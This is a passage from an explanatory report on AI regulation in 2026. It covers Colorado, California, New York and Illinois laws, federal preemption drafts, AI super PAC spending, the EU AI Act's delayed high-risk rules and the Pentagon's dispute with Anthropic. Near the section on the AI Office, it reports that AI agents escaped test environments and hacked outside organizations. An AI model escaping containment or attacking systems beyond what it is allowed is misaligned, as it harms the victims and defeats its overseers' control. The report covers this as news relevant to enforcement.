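| Appeal | Yes, with human review if technically feasible | Human review and reconsideration, if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defense for companies that find and fix their own violations and follow a recognized risk framework | Attorney general only; 60 days to fix most violations, until 2030 |

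PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its outcomes. Parts of the new text are better drafted. The old appeal clause required only "human review", while the new law requires a trained reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision, considers the primary evidence, and does not default to the system's output. The new law also voids contracts that make a vendor or an employer pay for the other's discrimination.

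But legislators in 2024 were worried about discrimination, and their successors removed the duty to look for it. In the earlier example, a hiring tool selects men more often than women. Under the new law, a rejected woman can ask for a person to read her CV, and she may get an interview. Neither she nor the reviewer will see the gap between men and women, because that takes data on all the applicants. The old law required the employer to assess the tool for such gaps every year and report any discrimination it found. The attorney general could demand the assessments, but the public could not.

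Human review of a CV is almost always technically feasible, but whether it is commercially reasonable depends on how many applicants request it. In the earlier example of 2,000 applicants, all 1,900 whose CVs no recruiter read could request a review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take one recruiter about 317 hours, or roughly eight weeks. The exception to human review could therefore be widest where software has replaced the most human judgment, unless the attorney general's rules narrow it.

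"Retreated" is therefore the better word, at least for oversight, because the state gave up the information it needed to find a pattern. Individuals kept most of their rights and gained a deadline. Since the 2024 duties never applied to anyone, Coloradans will still have more rights in January than they have now.

Those rights will depend on the attorney general, who has a very small budget to enforce them. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law covers decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, schooling, health care and public benefits, but exempts some insurers and medical providers. From January 2028 the attorney general must tell legislators how many cases the office has brought and how many companies received time to fix violations. That requirement and the 60-day grace period for fixing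 violations both expire at the start of 2030, so the statute guarantees only two reports.

### What California and New York cut

Colorado's laws concern the use of AI in decisions about people. California and New York have also regulated the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. Fines run up to $1 million per violation.

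SB 53 followed a far stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to include a way to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. An early version of SB 53 kept the annual audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before passage. California therefore relies on each company's own account of its safety work. A company can be fined for false statements, but no independent body has to check its account.

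New York's RAISE Act was weakened even more after legislators passed it. The version they passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers.

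So both states gained information that companies did not have to give them in 2024, but not the power to stop a release. The missing audits became law in Illinois in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill requiring large developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). One argument for having fifty legislatures is that an idea that fails in California can be considered again in Illinois.

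### The patchwork argument

The usual argument against state AI laws is that they create a "patchwork" of rules. Developers sell the same model in every state, so a company has to either track every state's rules or build to the strictest, which lets one state's voters set policy for everybody else. Much of the cost of compliance is also fixed, so it falls hardest on small firms. If complying with a law takes $50,000 of legal work, that is 5 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 million and 0.01 percent for one that earns $500 million.

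State AI laws differ in whom they cover and what they require. California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes "vastly different thresholds" for who is covered. California's rules apply only to businesses that fall under its privacy law, so they don't cover many automated systems. In Connecticut, according to Mills, employers have had to disclose in layoff notices since October whether AI was involved. A company with staff in all three states has to work out three sets of obligations.

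How much this costs is less clear. The thousand or more AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, which supporters of preemption often cite, are a poor measure because most bills never become law. In a letter on Colorado's draft rules, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had made only a non-binding offer to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The complaint about timing is fair, since companies will see the final rules shortly before they apply. Without a cost estimate, though, nobody can show that the burden is reasonable or that it is excessive.

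States and their allies reply that the frontier laws put little burden on small firms, since the main duties start at $500 million in revenue. They add that legislators copy each other, as New York did when it adopted California's language. Colorado also accepts the notice that lenders already send under federal credit law, if that notice covers what Colorado requires. The value of a single national rule also depends on what it contains. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors stronger rules, objects that preemption turns a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum.

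The patchwork argument is strongest for laws on the use of AI, because their thresholds and required notices differ from state to state. It is weakest for the frontier laws, which are similar from state to state and cover a few rich companies. Yet the most developed proposal in Congress would preempt the frontier laws and leave the laws on AI use in place.

### A federal standard in exchange

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that proposal on June 4, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties. The 269-page discussion draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would suspend for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use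 or deploy a model.

Colorado's rules on decisions made with AI would thus largely survive. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to a document from Trahan's office. The laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call points out that the bill does not distinguish this from preemption.

This division is logical because a company trains a model once for the whole country, while a Denver employer's hiring decisions affect local applicants. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft would also replace much of the state regulation it removed. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks that cover the theft of model weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risk that a model used internally might evade oversight. The draft uses California's figures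 to define a catastrophic risk as one of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It adds audits, which California dropped, and fines of up to $1 million per day. State attorneys general could still enforce these standards.

The draft could bring Californians more oversight of frontier developers than SB 53 provides. The gain would be smaller in Illinois, which already requires audits. For three years, every state would lose the ability to respond to new problems in how companies build models, even though new models arrive every few months. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

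Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft bill in Congress before Politico published the text on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the evaluators who test models would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard is hard to meet, although neither SB 53 nor RAISE lets the state block a model at all. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The leak embarrassed the company partly because it was funding the other side of that argument in the elections.

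### The money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI rules in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports these details and cites a count showing that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

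*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. The clearest case was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, 42 percent of everything they spent on congressional primaries. Both networks also put money into state elections,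 as Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

Bores lost, but the result reflects poorly on both networks. His side had outspent its rival by nearly two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then became cautious. Sledge's analysis, published a week before the November vote, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

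AI companies were unpopular for several reasons, including data centers' electricity use and fear of job losses, and many of the Republicans the companies supported lost in a bad year for Republicans generally, so the results don't establish that voters chose state regulation over preemption. Still, politicians who write state AI laws have less reason to fear the industry's money now than in August 2025. Leading the Future started that month with about $100 million and has just over $20 million left.

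### Congress after the elections

In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that members were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick path to a law. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs. Democrats then won both chambers and take control in January 2027.

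That makes a bare ban on state laws unlikely, but strict federal rules still face a possible veto from Trump, which would take two-thirds of both chambers to override. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the standoff as an opening for a light-touch law. The obvious candidate is a bargain like the Obernolte–Trahan draft, because the White House wants preemption and many Democrats want duties on developers. The groups that fought the draft in June would fight it again, and they have less reason to accept a weak deal now that their opponents have lost the House and Senate.

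Meanwhile, New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's replacement law and California's rules on automated decisions are all due to start to apply on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes.

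## The European Union's delay of its high-risk AI rules

Unlike the US Congress, the European Union has passed a general law on AI. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over the next three years. On July 27, 2026, an amending law postponed the largest group of duties, six days before they were due to start. These duties cover "high-risk" systems and include the EU's main rules on how people must supervise AI in hiring, policing, lending and similar areas.

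### What the act demands of high-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk if its maker intends it for a sensitive use that the act lists, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device.

The act divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. In the earlier CV-scoring example, the software vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The vendor must assess the tool's risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and test its accuracy. It must also build in automatic logs so that someone can later work out what went wrong.

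Article 14 deals with human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the marked-up text of the act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
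- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

A hiring tool that gave recruiters only a score from 1 to 100, without showing what lowered it, would probably not meet this standard, because recruiters could not interpret the score.

Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The employer must monitor the tool, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

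Articles 14 and 26 would each achieve little alone. An override button is of little use if recruiters have no time to press it, and even a careful recruiter can do little with a tool that reveals nothing. Even together, the articles do not require a person to check every decision. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26 leaves employers free to organize their own staff. The act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. All of these rules depend on human overseers catching errors, which they often fail to do.

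### The delay and the other cuts

The European Commission proposed its amendments on November 19, 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Legislators then separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package and rushed them through so that the new dates would become law before the old deadline passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

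*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, delays the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, by sixteen months to December 2, 2027. It delays those for product components by a year to August 2, 2028. The regulation changes other parts of the AI Act but leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 as it was.

Machinery was the most contested issue. Under the 2024 act, the high-risk rules applied directly to AI safety components in machines. The amended act leaves these components to the EU's separate machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028. The Commission must carry over Article 14 but not Article 26, so the maker of a factory robot will have to design it for human oversight, but the AI Act will not oblige the factory's owner to assign a competent person to oversee it. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint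 paper by a network of digital rights groups and eight partners including Amnesty International, objects that machinery law was never meant to deal with problems such as bias or the monitoring of workers.

The definition of a "safety component" also became narrower. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that solely improves convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count. A production-line camera that checks paint for scratches would fall outside the rules, while one that stops a robot arm when somebody comes close would be covered. A component still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, however its provider labels it. EDRi nevertheless expects providers to present some risky systems as mere optimization tools.

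The EU has also softened the duty to train staff. Since February 2025, companies that provide or use any AI system had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The change is small, but it weakened a duty that already applied, so it fits the strict definition of erosion better than the delay does. The delay also makes the change matter more, because until Article 26 takes effect, the softened duty is the act's only training requirement for a recruiter who uses a scoring tool.

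Finally, the EU reduced the information available to the public about systems exempt from the high-risk rules. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk, even in a listed area, if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs to a standard format might qualify for this exemption, but a tool that scores applicants almost certainly would not, because the act always treats profiling of individuals in these areas as high-risk. Providers that claim the exemption must register their systems in a public EU database.

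The Commission wanted to abolish this registration. Legislators kept it but removed two items from the entries. EDRi identifies these as the countries where the system is on sale and the provider's reasons for exempting itself. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, but researchers and campaigners cannot, so they will find it harder to spot a provider that has wrongly exempted itself.

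### What the EU kept and added

EU legislators kept the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some critics had feared they would drop. It requires certain deployers to describe whom a system could harm and how people will oversee it. Deployers can now refer to parts of an existing privacy assessment instead of repeating the work, but EDRi worries that they will treat the privacy assessment as sufficient even for risks unrelated to personal data. The duty takes effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. It mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers, so an ordinary private employer does not have to assess its hiring tool in this way.

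Most of the act's transparency duties, including telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot, started on schedule on August 2, 2026. Providers must also mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text, but those with systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply.

A new ban also took effect on December 2, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it built the system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Like Minnesota's law on "nudification", the ban holds the maker of the tool responsible as well as its user.

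Another change could help expose discrimination. An employer that wants to know whether a tool rejects applicants of one ethnicity more often needs data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The amended act lets more companies process such data when it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but does not require them to check for bias. EDRi opposes the change because it brings more sensitive data into AI development.

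The largest addition expands the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. The office now also has sole responsibility for most systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as chatbots, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand access to these systems, inspect and seal offices, and appoint independent auditors. To force a company to cooperate, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion in annual revenue.

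The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, with the company's name and any penalty. The US government has published nothing comparable about how it decides whether to hold back a model. But the office has limited independence because it is part of the Commission, which proposed the delay. It is also uncertain whether the office will have enough staff. The European Parliament and Council of the EU wrote that the Commission should give it enough permanent experts, but only in the preamble, which is not binding.

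### Two hiring tools, two months apart

A vendor that first sells a CV-scoring tool in November 2027 may never have to comply with all the high-risk rules, while a competitor that first sells a nearly identical tool in January 2028 must comply with them from the start.

The reason is that systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their designs later change significantly. The exemption depends on when that type and model was first sold, so the vendor could still sell the November tool to thousands of new employers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules. The exemption also covers deployers, so Article 26 would not apply to those employers.

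| | First sold November 2027 | First sold January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor must design for human oversight | No | Yes |
| Employer must assign a competent overseer | No | Yes |
| Employer must tell applicants under the AI Act | No | Yes |
| Tools intended for public authorities | Must comply by August 2, 2030 | Must comply from the start |
| After a significant design change | All high-risk rules apply | Vendor may need a new assessment |

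The 2024 act already contained this exemption, but with a cutoff in August 2026. Moving the cutoff also exempts every tool that vendors launch during the sixteen extra months. For people who apply through those tools, the delay could last far longer than that. EDRi points out that the later cutoff also gives vendors a reason to rush products to market before the new deadline.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. The preamble to the 2024 act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to the November tool because its vendor never had to make such an assessment.

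Changing the tool's logo would clearly not end the exemption, but marketing the tool as a way to choose employees for dismissal clearly would, because that is a new purpose. Replacing the language model that reads the CVs would probably end it too, since a new model could change the tool's accuracy and bias. Vendors that build on language models replace them often, so many exemptions may not last long. However, the rule also gives vendors a reason not to update an old tool, even when an update would make it fairer.

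### Other protections for applicants

Until December 2027, the EU's main rule on human review of hiring decisions is in its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

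In the earlier example, the 1,900 applicants whose CVs no recruiter read would have a good argument that software alone rejected them. If a recruiter had genuinely considered each of them with the help of the score, Article 22 would probably not apply.

The Commission proposed to loosen this rule in another part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the right with a list of conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, an employer has trouble arguing that automation is necessary when its recruiters could read the CVs. The proposal would remove that objection but keep the right to ask for human intervention afterward. Applicants would then depend more on using that right, as they will in Colorado from January.

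The proposal is not yet law. EU governments agreed their position on the GDPR changes on October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and must negotiate the final text with the Parliament. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a campaign site that scores members on privacy.

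Applicants have also lost a possible route to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Both powers would have helped rejected applicants, who cannot inspect the software themselves. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate update to product liability law, which EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software but compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a discriminatory rejection.

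### Who wanted the delay, and why

The official explanation for the delay is mostly that the technical standards for high-risk AI were late. Under EU product law, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows an approved standard. Without one, each vendor has to guess what "effectively overseen" means, and regulators in 27 countries may judge the guess differently. Many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules were also late. The European Parliament and Council of the EU concluded that starting on time would have raised costs too much.

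This is a serious argument, since a duty that nobody can interpret or enforce provides little oversight, as New York's experience with its hiring law shows. But standards bodies and governments caused the problem, and much of the harm from the delay falls on people subject to AI decisions. EDRi argues that the Commission should have supplied guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. The standards may still not be ready by December 2027, and if they are late again, companies will have a precedent for requesting more time.

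The other stated aim was competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the act's main duties for two years. EDRi complains that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and produced no robust impact assessment. It also reports that Germany, industry and sympathetic members of the Parliament pressed hard to exempt machinery, which became the central dispute in the final negotiations.

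The United States also applied pressure, though its effect is harder to trace. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. That November, days after the Commission published its proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel tariffs to looser EU digital rules. The pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen its laws. But the outcome suits German manufacturers better than American AI companies, since machinery makers won their exemption while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still have their duties as model developers and now face a stronger AI Office.

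EDRi and its partners call the result "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". They are especially concerned that if companies can reopen a law between its passage and its start date, they can lobby against the same duty twice, with less public attention the second time. Colorado's 2024 act was also reopened before it took effect.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has the opposite complaint, that the AI Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are excessive. She hoped that the EU would fix this. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. White & Case similarly tells its business clients that the extra time does not materially reduce the work they have to do.

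Raposo is largely right about the text, since a vendor that launches a hiring tool in 2028 will face almost the same demands as it would have in 2026. But the delay is more than "cosmetic", because it could leave thousands of employers with tools that never have to meet those demands. EDRi is right about that problem, but "rollback" is too strong a word for what happened to the high-risk rules. The EU broke its promise, but it can still deliver most of what it promised.

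### The first test of the AI Office

The Commission has moved faster against the developers of general-purpose models. Their duties did not change, and since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The office's first targets are OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organizations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations. In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the breaches and whether they had affected anyone in the EU. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the requests as the rules' first test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies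 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have the authority to act. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

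The act covers "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. That definition fits poorly with agents that escaped into the real world. If the companies' lawyers prevail, the AI Office will be able to investigate a chatbot that millions of people use, but not the internal tests in which a developer first finds out what a new model can do.

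## Military AI and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military purposes, and American state laws do not govern how the armed forces use AI. In the United States, the main limit on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's own policy. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two further limits in its contracts with the department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department responded by declaring the company a security risk.

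### What the Pentagon's own rule requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make sure that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

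Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a summary by a government technology vendor, notes that the directive neither explicitly bans lethal autonomous weapons nor requires a "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. A commander could exercise the judgment the directive requires by sending a drone to search a particular valley for two hours for a particular type of tank, then letting the drone choose which tanks to hit. The wording is flexible partly because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

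The directive is stricter about what happens before a weapon is fielded. Every system needs rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests. Some autonomous weapons also need review and approval by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing program. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. DefenseScoop (2023) lists other categories that get special treatment, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

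Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the update for leaving the key phrase as ambiguous as before. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, the police or border agencies. CNAS (2023), a defense think tank, observed that changing the phrase would have been very significant because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it.

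The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force, since *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating its definitions in July 2026. But the secretary of defense can rewrite the directive at any time. A 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of a change, but does not require it to get permission.

That June, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Some senators want a firmer limit on military AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.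 A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A statute would matter more than another directive because a secretary could not waive it without Congress's permission.

### Two contract terms

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For more than a year, officials did not treat these limits as a danger. With the limits in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. These details come from the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's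 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It considered Claude too unreliable to run lethal weapons on its own, and it argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

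On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to an undisputed account of the meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the "any lawful use" term. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its restrictions. He was therefore treating Claude as both too dangerous to buy and essential.

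Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to the military. The formal letter reached the company on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

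### How rivals responded

Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the lawful-use term, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the weapons clause it published applied only where law or department policy already required human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" judgment. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language against deliberate surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Google, which had dropped its own pledge against weapons work in 2025, reportedly accepted any lawful use that spring.

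Many employees of these companies nevertheless supported Anthropic in court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a supporting brief from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in a personal capacity. Four technology trade groups filed another. One of them, CCIA, later complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) about the uncertainty facing contractors. A company that wants a competitor's contract can still worry about receiving the same label in its next negotiation.

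### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Procurement law, section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
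| Decision | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why officials acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot access or shut down a deployed model | It shapes each new version through training |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence "slim". It was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after two of the three actions it had to justify. She also noted that officials were still discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos. News reports in the record indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos in April. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. MeriTalk notes that her ruling left the department free to pick another vendor by lawful means.

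The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. In April they declined to suspend the designation because they were unwilling to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their September opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own terms.

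The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two legal interpretations are compatible. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while the majority found that a customer was reacting to a refused contract term. The record partly supports both findings, because Hegseth had announced the penalty for refusal in advance and then publicly accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal".

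Together, the rulings let the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar its contractors from using it on Defense Department work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott order. Anthropic can therefore still sell to civilian agencies, and to military contractors for work outside the Defense Department.

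On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

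### The case for leaving it to the government

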